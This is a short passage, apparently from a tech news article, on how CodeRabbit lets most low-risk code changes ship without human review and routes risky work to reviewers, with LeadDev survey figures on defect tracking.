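CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer ships risky work without requesting human review, it sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer. Few companies could copy this immediately. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 22% said their organizations track the defects that reach production. Without tracking those defects, a team can't tell how many its reviewers miss.
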